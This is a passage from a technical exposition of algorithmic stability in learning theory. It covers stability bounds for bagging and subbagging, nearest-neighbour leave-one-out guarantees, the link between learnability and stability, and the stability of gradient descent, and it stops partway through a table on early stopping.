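Elisseeff and colleagues extended the definitions to randomised algorithms in 2005. For hypothesis stability, they train with and without an example using the same random choices, and average the change in loss over those choices as well as over the data. In bagging, they keep the same resamples and delete the example wherever it occurs. For uniform stability, they average the loss over the random choices first, then take the worst case over samples and test points. Once the random choices are fixed, the algorithm's output may depend on the order of its examples. The bounds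 on the average squared gap therefore need a new proof, and both of their terms become four times as large.

The effect of subbagging on stability then follows from a short argument. Removing an example changes only the predictors whose resamples contained it, which is a fraction m/n of them. Let β(m) be the stability of the original algorithm when it trains on m examples. Under absolute error, the subbagged algorithm has stability

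$$\beta_{\mathrm{bag}}\le\frac mn\,\beta(m) .$$

If β(m) = a/m for some constant a, this gives a/n, the stability the algorithm already had on the full sample. This agrees with Breiman's results for nearest neighbours. Elisseeff and colleagues report a better bound for a bagged support vector machine, but only because they keep the penalty fixed relative to the total loss instead of the average loss. Each resample has fewer distinct examples, so the penalty has more weight.

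For an algorithm with no stability, β(m) can be 1 and the bound is m/n. The bound then reaches 1/√n only if each resample has at most √n examples, or 100 out of 10,000. The high-probability bound also has a term for the random choice of resamples. With losses between 0 and 1, this term is 0.38 for 50 resamples at 95% confidence. Elisseeff and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that bagging improves performance.

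### A guarantee for any bounded algorithm

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, obtained a much stronger result by averaging over which example is removed. Let ŷ be the average prediction at x over all possible resamples, and ŷ\i the same average after removing example i from the data. Write s = m/n for the fraction of examples in each resample. If the original algorithm's predictions always lie between 0 and 1, then for every sample and every x

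$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat y-\hat y^{\setminus i}\big)^2\;\le\;\frac{1}{4(n-1)}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s} .$$

The theorem assumes nothing else about the algorithm or the data, which need not be independent draws. With n = 10,000 and resamples of half the data, the root mean square change is at most 0.005. By Markov's inequality, at most 100 of the 10,000 examples can each move the prediction by more than 0.05. The same bound holds for ordinary bagging if s is the probability that a resample contains a given example, which is about 0.632, so s/(1 − s) is about 1.7.

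The proof is easiest when each example enters a resample r independently with probability s. Let ŷᵣ be the prediction after training on r. Removing example i means averaging only over the resamples that omit it, so

$$\hat y-\hat y^{\setminus i}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_r\big(\hat y_r,\mathbf 1\{i\in r\}\big)}{1-s} .$$

An example has a large effect only if its presence in a resample is strongly correlated with the prediction. But the n presences are independent, and one quantity can't be strongly correlated with many independent ones. The squared covariances between the presences and ŷᵣ add up to at most s(1 − s) times the variance of ŷᵣ, which is at most 1/4 because ŷᵣ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by (1 − s)² and by n gives the bound, with n in place of n − 1. The n − 1 arises because fixing the size of the resamples makes the presences slightly negatively correlated.

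The table gives the limits for n = 10,000. The last column is the most that removing any single example can change the prediction.

| Examples in each resample | Limit on root mean square change | Limit on largest change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 9,900 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The bounds in both columns are close to the best possible without further assumptions. For the average change, Soloff and colleagues construct an algorithm that comes within a factor of about π of their bound on the share of influential examples. For the largest change, they use a rule that predicts 1 if x is among its training inputs and 0 otherwise. After subbagging, the rule predicts s at a training input, and removing that input changes the prediction to 0. Bagging therefore can't guarantee uniform stability better than s.

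The theorem also describes an average over all possible resamples, which nobody can compute. Two averages over separate sets of B random resamples differ randomly, with a standard deviation of up to 1/√(2B). This limit is 0.1 for 50 resamples, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.005 can take 20,000. Soloff and colleagues note that matching the ideal guarantee requires on the order of n resamples, which is usually unrealistic.

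A test that can only run the original algorithm and look at its output cannot reliably show that the algorithm is already stable and doesn't need bagging. Soloff and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Kim and Barber that proves this. Suppose an algorithm counts as stable if at most 5% of examples have a large effect, and the test may certify an unstable algorithm at most 5% of the time. With only n examples available, the test will certify even a perfectly stable algorithm at most 5.3% of the time.

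### Experiments

Soloff and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data. They used 10,000 resamples of half the data and measured how much removing each example changed the prediction at one new input. For n = 500, the theorem allows at most 25 examples to change the prediction by more than 0.1.

Logistic regression with 200 features and almost no penalty was highly unstable at n = 500, and so were regression trees up to 50 levels deep. A small neural network slightly exceeded the theorem's limit. Subbagging made all three more stable, and the subbagged logistic regression and trees stayed within the limit. At n = 1,000, logistic regression was already stable without subbagging. The resamples had only 500 examples each, so each fit to a resample was unstable, but the average of these fits was about as stable as the single fit to all the data.

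Classification is harder to stabilise because choosing the most probable label can turn a tiny change in the average into a different answer. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, studied this with classifiers that assigned each death one of five causes, using 6,115 records of interviews with relatives of the deceased. Subbagging with 500 resamples greatly reduced the average instability of unstable classifiers but slightly increased that of stable ones. They attribute the increase to the noise from using finitely many resamples.

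The effect of subbagging also depended on how much of the training data changed. For one decision tree, removing a single record changed 0.2% of predicted labels on average, and subbagging raised this to 1.3%. When Edelhertz and colleagues instead resampled the whole training set, subbagging reduced the share of labels that changed from 31.7% to 12.5%.

Their most consistent results came from combining subbagging with a rule that returns several labels when the top probabilities are close, which brought instability near zero. This is partly because their measure counts the answers "cancer" and "cancer or infection" as full agreement. The rule helped much less under a stricter measure that penalises the extra label.

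### Other changes to the data, and unbounded predictions

*Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber and Samworth, 2026) extends the theorem to averages over any random distortion of the data, and to any kind of change the average should withstand. For instance, adding random noise to the data before training can protect against corrupted values. For bagging, the result also covers resamples that favour some examples. If example i enters each resample independently with probability sᵢ, the bound becomes 1/(4n) times the largest value of sᵢ/(1 − sᵢ), so a single example that is almost always included can make the bound too large to be useful.

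They also show that privacy does not explain bagging's stability. The resamples drawn with and without example i have distributions that differ by s in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. A privacy argument therefore limits the mean square change only to s², which is 0.25 for half-size resamples, however large n is. The direct bound is 0.000025 at n = 10,000.

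Other papers vary what the algorithm resamples or the kind of change it should be stable to. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for removing a feature when each predictor trains on a random subset of the input features. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that enough resamples make any bounded regression algorithm insensitive to its random seed. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the original guarantee to changes in several data points.

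These guarantees all require bounded predictions. For predictions without a fixed range, Soloff and colleagues replace the limit of 1/4 on the variance of ŷᵣ with the actual variance on the given data. The guarantee is then relative to that variance, and can be weak if a few extreme targets make the resampled predictors disagree widely. Another option is to clip every prediction to the range of the training targets. At most two examples, those with the highest and lowest targets, can change that range when removed, so the guarantee holds for nearly all the others.

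### What this stability does not provide

The theorem gives no guarantee about accuracy. Barber and Samworth list the tradeoff between stability and staying close to the original algorithm as an open question.

One drawback of subbagging is the bias that comes from training on fewer examples. Each resample is itself a random sample of m examples, so subbagging has the same average prediction over all training samples, and therefore the same bias, as the original algorithm trained on m examples. For a nearest-neighbour rule with inputs spread along a line, the nearest neighbour is about a hundred times as far away in resamples of 100 out of 10,000 examples as in the full data. Larger resamples reduce this bias but weaken the stability guarantee. Going from 50% to 95% of the data makes the limit on the root mean square change 4.4 times as large, though Edelhertz and colleagues found a neural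 network about as stable at 95% as at 50%.

The theorem doesn't guarantee low variance either. Combined with the Efron–Stein inequality, it bounds the variance of the bagged prediction by about s/(4(1 − s)). For s = 1/2 this bound is 1/4, which is already the largest possible variance of a quantity between 0 and 1. The variance reductions that Breiman measured therefore depend on properties of trees that the theorem does not use.

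Training error can also stay well below the risk after bagging. Take the memorising rule again, with 30% of labels equal to 1 and half-size resamples. At a training input with label 1, half of the resampled predictors have stored the label, so the average prediction is 0.5. Under absolute error, the training error is 0.15 and the risk is 0.30, however large n is. With ordinary bagging and a majority vote, most resamples contain any given example, so the vote returns the stored label and the gap is the full 0.30. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns an average over the removed examples at a test point fixed beforehand, whereas training error is measured at the inputs each predictor has stored.

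The leave-one-out error avoids this problem because it needs only hypothesis stability, which the theorem establishes for any bounded algorithm. The resulting guarantee is still weak. For n = 10,000 and half-size resamples, the Chebyshev bound shows with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.55 above the leave-one-out error. With resamples of 100 examples, the margin falls to 0.18.

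## Learning when the class of predictors has no limit on capacity

The leave-one-out guarantee for bagging is weak because it covers every bounded algorithm. A direct argument gives a much better guarantee for nearest-neighbour rules. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the majority label among the k closest training inputs. Its VC dimension is infinite, but each prediction depends on only k examples.

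### Nearest neighbours

Take a new input x and remove the i-th example from the sample. The prediction at x can change only if that example was one of the k nearest to x. Exactly k of the n examples are, and since all n are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be among them (with distance ties broken at random). Hence

$$\Pr\big(A(S)(x)\ne A(S^{\setminus i})(x)\big)\le\frac kn .$$

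The 0-1 loss changes only when the prediction does, so β_hyp ≤ k/n. This holds for every distribution and any number of features.

Devroye and Wagner proved a sharper bound, which Bousquet and Elisseeff quote:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{hyp}}\le\frac4n\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\approx\frac{1.6\sqrt k}{n} .$$

In k-nearest-neighbour classification, the probability that removing one of n training points at random changes a prediction is smaller than k/n once k is at least 3. The removed point is among the k nearest neighbours with probability k/n, but losing it can reverse the majority only if the vote was nearly tied. The probability of a near tie among k labels is at most of order 1/√k, so the probability of a changed prediction is at most of order √k/n.

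Hypothesis stability is all that the leave-one-out error needs. Substituting k/n into the bound on the average squared difference gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S(R-R_{\mathrm{loo}})^2\le\frac{6k+1}{2n} .$$

The table applies Chebyshev's inequality to this bound and to the sharper one, for n = 10,000. Each entry limits the difference between the risk and the leave-one-out error with 95% probability.

| k | Limit using k/n | Limit using 1.6√k/n |
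|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Small values of k look better in the table, which Bousquet and Elisseeff find counter-intuitive, since a vote among many neighbours should be more robust to noise. The table shows only how well the leave-one-out error estimates the risk, and a classifier whose risk is easier to estimate can still have a higher risk. Suppose that each label is 1 with probability 0.2, whatever the input. A single nearest neighbour disagrees with the new label with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, so the risk is 32%. A vote among 101 neighbours almost always returns 0 and is wrong 20% of the time.

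A large k can also make the estimate less reliable. Kearns and Ron consider a rule that predicts the majority label of the whole sample when the labels are fair coin flips. If the sample contains equal numbers of each label, leaving out any example puts the opposite label in the majority, so every left-out example is misclassified. The leave-one-out error is then 1, although the risk is one half. The probability of such a sample is 8% for 100 examples and falls only as 1/√n. Kearns and Ron conclude that bounds for the leave-one-out error must in general grow as 1/δ, not as ln(1/δ).

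The same example is a nearest-neighbour rule with k = n − 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff mention exponential bounds on the leave-one-out error under 0-1 loss that do not depend on k. No such bound can hold for every k, because the probability of a large difference is of order 1/√n when k = n − 1.

Exponential bounds are possible for small k. If the inputs lie on a line, a training point can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most 2k others, k on each side. Replacing one example therefore changes at most 4k + 1 of the n terms in the leave-one-out error. For k = 1 and n = 10,000, McDiarmid's inequality implies that the leave-one-out error exceeds its mean by more than 0.061 with probability at most 5%.

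Uniform stability is trivial for the majority vote, as it is for any classifier that learns from its data under 0-1 loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff state that it is also trivial under absolute error. That is true if the rule returns the winning label, but not if it returns the average of the k labels. Replacing an example then swaps at most one of the k neighbours, so for labels between 0 and 1

$$\gamma\le\frac1k .$$

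A larger k now gives a tighter bound, which reverses the earlier preference for small k. With k = 100 and n = 10,000, γ is at most 0.01, and the second-moment bound keeps the risk within 0.19 of the training error with 95% probability. With k = 1 the bound is useless, as it should be, because the training error is always zero regardless of the risk.

None of these results guarantees a low risk. Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013), in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*, recall a "no free lunch" theorem: for any learning rule and any n, some distribution gives an expected excess risk above 1/4 over the best predictor of any kind. The difficult distributions spread probability over far more than n points and label them without any pattern, so the sample gives no information about the labels of the other points. Stability allows us to measure the error of a nearest-neighbour rule on the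 problem at hand, but no rule is guaranteed in advance to come close to the best predictor.

### What finite capacity implies about stability

For restricted classes of predictors, it is possible to guarantee a single rate of learning for all distributions. A class is learnable if some rule's expected excess risk, relative to the best predictor in the class, tends to zero at such a rate. In classification, this is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then achieves it.

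Kearns and Ron showed that finite VC dimension also implies a weak form of stability, called error stability. By uniform convergence, ERM on n examples and ERM on n − 1 examples both have a risk close to the lowest in the class, and neither can go below it, so the two risks are close to each other. However, the resulting bound is loose. For VC dimension 3 and n = 10,000, Kearns and Ron's lemma limits the change in risk to 0.24 with 95% probability. The proof doesn't use the fact that the two samples share all but one example, which might give a tighter bound.

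A second property of ERM leads further. Leaving out an example can never reduce the loss on that example. If it did, the predictor trained without zᵢ would have a lower loss at zᵢ, and a total loss on the other examples at least as low, so it would beat ERM's own choice on the full sample. Hence R_loo ≥ R_emp on every sample, and the absolute value in pointwise hypothesis stability is redundant:

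$$\beta_{\mathrm{pt}}=\mathbb{E}_S\,R_{\mathrm{loo}}-\mathbb{E}_S\,R_{\mathrm{emp}} .$$

Kearns and Ron use this property to prove what they call a sanity-check bound: for ERM over a class of finite VC dimension, the leave-one-out error is not much worse an estimate than the training error. Since the leave-one-out error is never below the training error, uniform convergence prevents it from falling far below the risk. Its mean is the average risk after training on n − 1 examples, which is close to the average risk after n. An estimate with nearly the right mean that is rarely far too low can't often be far too high. The bound is

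$$|R_{\mathrm{loo}}-R|\le\frac8\delta\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\big(\ln(9n/d)+2\big)}{n}} ,$$

where d is the VC dimension. For d = 3 and δ = 0.05, it falls below 1 only at about 1.8 million examples. Users of leave-one-out expect much more than this, but some dependence on d is unavoidable. For every d, Kearns and Ron construct an ERM whose leave-one-out error is wrong by at least order d/n with constant probability.

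The identity for β_pt also connects stability with generalisation. The expected leave-one-out error is the expected risk for n − 1 examples, and adding one example changes ERM's expected training error by at most M/n. For ERM, β_pt is therefore within M/n of the expected generalisation gap for n − 1 examples, so if one tends to zero, the other does too. This does not hold for learning rules in general, since the contrived rule described earlier has perfect pointwise stability and a large gap.

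Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002) wanted solutions to learning problems to be both predictive and robust, and their work joined the two requirements. As Villa and colleagues summarise it, the following conditions are equivalent for binary classification:

- the class is learnable;
- the excess risk of ERM tends to zero at one rate for all distributions;
- uniform convergence holds;
- the VC dimension is finite;
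- ERM is stable, in the sense that removing an example barely changes the loss at that example, for all but a vanishing fraction of samples and at one rate for all distributions.

A similar list holds for bounded regression with squared or absolute error, where a measure of capacity for real-valued functions replaces the VC dimension. Poggio and colleagues described the connection for a wider scientific audience in *Nature* in 2004.

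In classification, stability does not make any new class learnable. It also can't be an alternative to capacity in explaining why ERM works for all distributions, because ERM is stable for all distributions exactly when the class has finite capacity. But Mukherjee and colleagues use uniform convergence to prove that stability is necessary, so their proof doesn't cover problems where learning is possible without uniform convergence.

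### A convex problem in which uniform convergence fails

Such problems exist in what Vapnik called the general learning setting. Here an example z need not have a label, and the learner chooses an object w, of any kind, to minimise the expected loss ℓ(w, z). Classification, regression, clustering and density estimation all fit this description.

The masked-coordinate problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use to separate penalties from norm limits is a convex case. With the target at the origin, each example is just a random mask α, with 1 for the coordinates that are on and 0 for the rest. The loss of a vector w of length at most 1 is

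$$\ell(w,\alpha)=\sqrt{\sum_i\alpha_iw_i^2} .$$

Suppose there are n = 10 examples and 10,240 coordinates. Each coordinate has a probability of 1/1,024 of being off in all ten examples, so on average ten coordinates are off in all of them, and there is a more than 99.99% chance that at least one is. As before, a unit vector along such a coordinate has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of one half. With infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate is off in every example however large the sample is, so uniform convergence fails for every n.

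Adding a penalty λ‖w‖² to the empirical risk solves the problem. The origin has zero loss on every example, so minimising the penalised risk returns exactly the origin for any λ > 0. The penalty can also work when it does not favour the target. If the target is instead one unit along the first coordinate and λ = 0.1, the penalised rule returns exactly the target when the first coordinate is on in at least two of the ten examples, which has a probability of 98.9%.

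So far ERM has failed only through an unlucky choice, since the origin also has zero empirical risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove this escape by adding a small term to the loss:

$$\ell(w,\alpha)+0.01\sum_i2^{-i}(w_i-1)^2 .$$

The new term is strictly convex, so the empirical risk has only one minimiser. If coordinate j is off in every example, only the new term depends on w_j, and it pulls w_j to 1. Without the limit on length, the minimiser would therefore have length at least 1. By convexity, the minimiser within the limit must lie on the boundary and have length exactly 1. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the number, so the risk of any such w is at least

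$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha\sum_i\alpha_iw_i^2=\frac12\|w\|^2=\frac12 .$$

The origin has a risk of at most 0.01. With infinitely many coordinates, every ERM therefore has an excess risk of at least 0.49 regardless of sample size, while the penalised rule still learns.

ERM can also succeed where uniform convergence fails. Adding ‖w‖²/4 to the original loss instead makes it strongly convex, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' theorem limits ERM's expected excess risk to 18/n. But a vector of length t along a coordinate that is always off in the sample has empirical risk t²/4 and risk t/2 + t²/4. The gap of t/2 doesn't shrink as n grows, and such vectors exist at every distance from the origin, so uniform convergence fails even among predictors close to the best one.

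This seems to contradict Vapnik, who had proved that uniform convergence is necessary for ERM to succeed in a strict sense. He wanted to exclude trivial problems, such as an arbitrarily complex class with one extra predictor that beats all the others on every example. ERM always picks that predictor, so capacity is irrelevant. Strict success therefore also requires that if we discard every predictor whose risk is below some threshold c, the lowest empirical risk among the rest still approaches their lowest risk. In the strongly convex problem with c = 0.1, the vector with t = 0.2 remains because its risk is 0.11, but its empirical risk is only 0.01. ERM therefore fails the strict test, even though it solves the problem and no single predictor beats all the others on every example once the targets vary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reasonably conclude that the strict definition excludes too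 much.

### Stability as the condition for learnability

If neither uniform convergence nor ERM is necessary, something else must separate the learnable problems from the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses, a problem is learnable if and only if there is a learning rule A with two properties. The first is stability to replacement, on average over which example is replaced:

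$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big|\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)-\ell(A(S),z)\big|\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stable}}(n)$$

for every sample, every choice of replacements and every z. The second is that A asymptotically minimises the empirical risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_{\mathrm{emp}}(A(S))-\inf_fR_{\mathrm{emp}}(f)\Big]\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{erm}}(n)$$

for every distribution. Both limits must tend to zero as n grows.

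One direction follows from adding two bounds, as for a penalty. The expected gap is at most ε_stable, and the expected empirical risk is at most ε_erm above the lowest risk in the class, so the expected excess risk is at most ε_stable + ε_erm.

To prove the other direction, take any rule that learns and train it on only √n of the n examples. Replacing an unused example changes nothing, so the average change in loss is at most M√n/n = M/√n. The new rule is therefore stable, and it still learns because √n grows without limit as n does.

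The remaining step is to show that the new rule nearly minimises the empirical risk. The original rule has to work for every distribution, including the uniform distribution over the n examples in S, under which the risk is the empirical risk on S. A few draws from this distribution form a small random subset of S, provided that no example is drawn twice. The original rule, trained on such a subset, must therefore come close to the lowest empirical risk on the whole sample.

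If we allow random choices, the same construction gives full uniform stability. The rule trains on a random subset of √n examples, so each example affects the predictor with probability at most 1/√n. For convex losses, we can average the predictors trained on different subsets instead of picking one at random, and the rule becomes subbagging with √n examples in each resample.

The proof shows that the theorem's stability requirement is weak. With 10,000 examples, the constructed rule is stable because it ignores 9,900 of them. If the original rule has an excess risk of 1/√n, or 0.01, the constructed rule is guaranteed only n^(−1/4), or 0.1. The theorem therefore identifies which problems are learnable but gives no useful learning rates.

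It also doesn't imply that every successful rule is stable. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, the learner chooses a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1 and loses 1 whenever a new number falls in its set. Their rule returns the sample, or the empty set if some number occurs twice. For a continuous distribution, the rule's empirical risk is 1 and its risk is 0. It learns under every distribution, but it is unstable and far from minimising the empirical risk. For a learnable problem, a rule with any two of these properties also has the third: a small excess risk, a small gap and a nearly minimal empirical risk. In classification, a nearly minimal empirical risk is enough to give the other two, so every approximate ERM learns, but in the general setting some approximate ERMs can fail.

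The paper describes one rule that solves every learnable problem. For a given n, it searches over all functions from samples to randomised predictions and picks the one with the lowest sum of worst-case excess empirical risk and worst-case change in loss when one example is replaced. This is regularisation applied to learning rules instead of predictors, with instability as the penalty. The search is infeasible because, even with only 1,000 possible data points and ten examples, it would have to choose an output for each of about 3 × 10²³ possible samples.

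The theorem gives no test for learnability comparable to computing a VC dimension, because its condition is that a suitable rule exists. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped for a more combinatorial condition. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues showed in *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019) that no such condition can cover the general setting. They found a learning problem whose learnability cannot be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics.

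The guarantee also holds only on average over samples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct a problem in which every ERM learns and is stable on average, but has an excess risk of 1 with probability of order 1/√n. A standard remedy is to split the data into about ln(2/δ) + 1 parts, train a separate predictor on each part except the last, and keep the one that does best on the last part. The bound then depends on ln(1/δ), but each predictor has fewer training examples.

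### How many more examples ERM needs

The masked-coordinate problem needs about 2ⁿ coordinates to make ERM fail on n examples, so with 10,000 coordinates ERM fails only up to about 13 examples. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that ERM can also fail in much lower dimensions. His lower bound on the number of examples that ERM needs grows in proportion to the dimension d instead of its logarithm.

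The construction starts from 2^(d/6) unit vectors in d dimensions, chosen so that the inner product of any two is at most 1/2. For each example, a random half of these vectors are active. The loss at w is the larger of 1/2 and the greatest inner product between w and an active vector. This loss is convex and changes by at most the distance w moves.

The loss at a special vector is 1 when that vector is active and 1/2 otherwise, so its risk is 3/4. The loss at the origin is 1/2 on every example, which is the lowest possible. After n examples, the probability that a given special vector has never been active is 2⁻ⁿ. If n is at most d/6, then with probability above 63% at least one special vector has never been active. That vector has an empirical risk of 1/2, so ERM may return it, with an excess risk of 1/4.

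In 10,000 dimensions, ERM can therefore fail with 1,666 examples. At that sample size, a penalised rule that balances fit and stability has an expected excess risk of at most 0.05 over the best vector of length at most 1. Feldman also proved that the linear dependence on d persists for smooth losses and when the algorithm adds a lasso penalty. The lasso result is consistent with the penalty's lack of curvature, which prevents it from providing the stability that a squared norm does.

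A small change to the construction gives the dependence on accuracy. If each example activates a special vector with a small probability proportional to ε, a vector that escapes has excess risk of order ε, and escapes remain likely until n is of order d/ε. ERM also needs the 1/ε² examples that any method needs, so it needs at least on the order of d/ε + 1/ε² examples. *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) proves that this many examples also suffice for every ERM, up to logarithmic factors.

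Uniform convergence requires even more examples. In the version where half of the vectors are active, the empirical risks of 2^(d/6) vectors fluctuate independently. The largest fluctuation is of order √(d/n), so keeping it below ε takes about d/ε² examples. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, a stable method needs 10,000 examples, ERM needs a million, and uniform convergence needs a hundred million.

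## Gradient descent: stability from limited training

A penalty is one way to get the stability that ERM lacks in these convex problems. Another is to stop training before it reaches the minimum. Most modern models learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small steps, each of which reduces the loss on a single training example. Step t picks an example at random, numbered iₜ, and sets

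$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\nabla\ell(w_t,z_{i_t}) .$$

The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which that example's loss rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. The step size ηₜ sets how far the weights move. If the steps are small and few, no single example can move the weights far. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used this to bound γ in *Train faster, generalize better*.

### Two runs that differ in one example

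Suppose the loss is convex in the weights and its slope is at most L. Suppose also that it is smooth, meaning that moving the weights a distance d changes the gradient by at most s·d, and that no step size exceeds 2/s. If SGD runs on S and on S⁽ⁱ⁾ from the same starting weights and with the same random choices, the two runs are identical until they first pick example i.

At most steps both runs use the same example. Let u be the difference between their weights and g the difference between their gradients. For a smooth convex loss, g·u is at least ‖g‖²/s, so

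$$\|u-\eta g\|^2=\|u\|^2-2\eta\,g\cdot u+\eta^2\|g\|^2\le\|u\|^2-\eta\Big(\frac2s-\eta\Big)\|g\|^2\le\|u\|^2 .$$

A shared example therefore never pushes the runs apart. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηL. On average each step adds at most 2ηL/n. Adding up all T steps, and multiplying by L to turn a distance between weights into a difference in loss, gives

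$$\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t .$$

As for other randomised algorithms, γ is defined here using losses averaged over the random choices. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, and the class of predictors can be as rich as we like.

### One pass and many passes

With n = 10,000, L = 1 and a step size of 1/√n = 0.01, one pass over the data takes 10,000 steps, so the step sizes add up to 100 and γ is at most 0.02. The bound rises to 0.2 after ten passes and 1 after fifty, where it is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. Averaging the weights over all steps halves these bounds, because late steps then affect only a few of the averaged weights.

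To bound the risk we also need the optimisation error, which is the empirical risk minus the lowest empirical risk in the class. As before, the expected excess risk is at most the expected optimisation error plus γ. Nemirovski and Yudin showed that the optimisation error of the averaged weights is at most B²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2, where B is the distance from the starting weights to the minimiser. With B = 1, the bounds are as follows.

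| Passes | Optimisation error, η = 0.01 | Instability, η = 0.01 | Bound on excess risk | Best η | Bound with best η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0058 | 0.0173 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.106 | 0.0007 | 0.0145 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.005 | 0.00007 | 0.0142 |

At a fixed step size, further training soon harms stability more than it improves fit. If the user reduces the step size to suit the number of passes, extra passes do no harm, and the bound settles at √2·BL/√n. Hardt and colleagues stress that this result covers repeated passes over the same examples, which are usual in practice. The older theory of SGD covered only a single pass.

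The sum of the step sizes acts like 1/λ in regularised learning. One pass with η = 0.01 and averaged weights has γ ≤ 0.01. Regularised learning has the same bound when λ = 0.01, which is the best λ for the same n, L and B.

If each example's loss is λ-strongly convex, training can go on indefinitely. With η at most 1/s, a step on a shared example now shrinks the distance between the runs by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ, so earlier disturbances fade. Their total is at most a geometric series:

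$$\frac{2\eta L}{n}\big(1+(1-\eta\lambda)+(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\dots\big)=\frac{2L}{\lambda n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n} .$$

The slope of a strongly convex function grows without limit, so this version keeps the weights inside a ball, where L is finite. The bound has the same order as the one for the exact minimiser.

For single samples, the 2026 bounds of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen apply, at the cost of a factor of ln(1/δ).

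### How fast a stable method can converge

Full-batch gradient descent uses the average gradient over all n examples at every step. Replacing one example changes that average by at most 2L/n, so the bound is again γ ≤ 2ηL²T/n, now without any randomness. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Jin and Yu, 2018) shows that a linear loss attains this bound. If each example's loss is either Lw or −Lw, replacing one example of the first kind with one of the second changes the average slope by 2L/n, and after T steps the weights differ by exactly 2ηLT/n.

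They then use stability to limit the speed of optimisation. Whatever the algorithm, some smooth convex problem has an expected excess risk of at least c/√n, where c depends on the smoothness and the size of the domain. The proof uses a slightly biased coin whose direction of bias n flips can't reliably reveal. Since the excess risk is at most the optimisation error plus γ, the worst-case values satisfy

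$$\text{optimisation error}+\gamma\ge\frac{c}{\sqrt n} .$$

Now suppose that γ is at most a(T)/n after T steps and that the worst-case optimisation error doesn't depend on n. The inequality must hold for every n, and choosing √n = 2a(T)/c gives

$$\text{optimisation error}\ge\frac{c^2}{4\,a(T)} .$$

For gradient descent, a(T) is proportional to T, so its worst-case optimisation error on problems of this kind can't fall faster than 1/T, a rate it is known to reach.

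Nesterov's accelerated method combines each gradient with the direction of the previous step, and its error falls as 1/T². By the same inequality its instability must grow at least as fast as T². For quadratic losses Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\gamma\le\frac{4\eta L^2T^2}{n} .$$

With n = 10,000, η = 0.1 and L = 1, the bound on γ after a hundred steps is 0.4 for Nesterov's method and 0.002 for gradient descent. This comparison overstates the disadvantage of acceleration, because the two methods have not fitted the data equally well. On a quadratic loss, √T accelerated steps have the same bound on optimisation error as T steps of gradient descent and a bound on γ only twice as large, so acceleration mostly saves computation.

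Chen and colleagues conjectured that the T² bound holds for all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren disproved this in 2021 by showing that the method's instability can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The heavy ball method, which adds a fixed fraction of the previous step to the current one, is more stable on quadratic losses. Its γ grows only in proportion to T, but its error also falls only as 1/T.

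Chen and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 500 cases from a breast cancer dataset, then changed one case and refitted the model. The distance between the two sets of weights grew in proportion to the number of iterations, T, for gradient descent, SGD and the heavy ball method, and in proportion to T² for Nesterov's method.

### Early stopping as a choice between bias and variance

Chen and colleagues suggest stopping when the bound on γ has risen to meet the bound on the optimisation error. For gradient descent these are 2ηL²T/n and 2B²/(ηT), which are equal at

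$$T=\frac{B\sqrt n}{\eta L} .$$

The printed formula divides by the distance B instead of multiplying by it. This must be a mistake, because weights that have to move further need more steps. For B = L = 1, η = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the rule gives 1,000 steps and a bound of 0.04 on the excess risk.

They call the optimisation error a "computational bias" and treat stability as the corresponding variability. The earlier ridge regression example, with 200 examples and 50 features, lets us check how good the comparison is. Start from zero and run full-batch gradient descent on half the average squared error. Each step moves the weights a fraction η of the way to the least squares solution w* + e, so after t steps

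$$w=\big(1-(1-\eta)^t\big)(w^*+e) .$$

Early stopping therefore shrinks the least squares solution, just as the penalty did with its factor of 1/(1 + λ). For η = 0.1:

| Steps | Optimisation error | Expected gap | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.205 | 0.349 | 0.042 | 0.391 |
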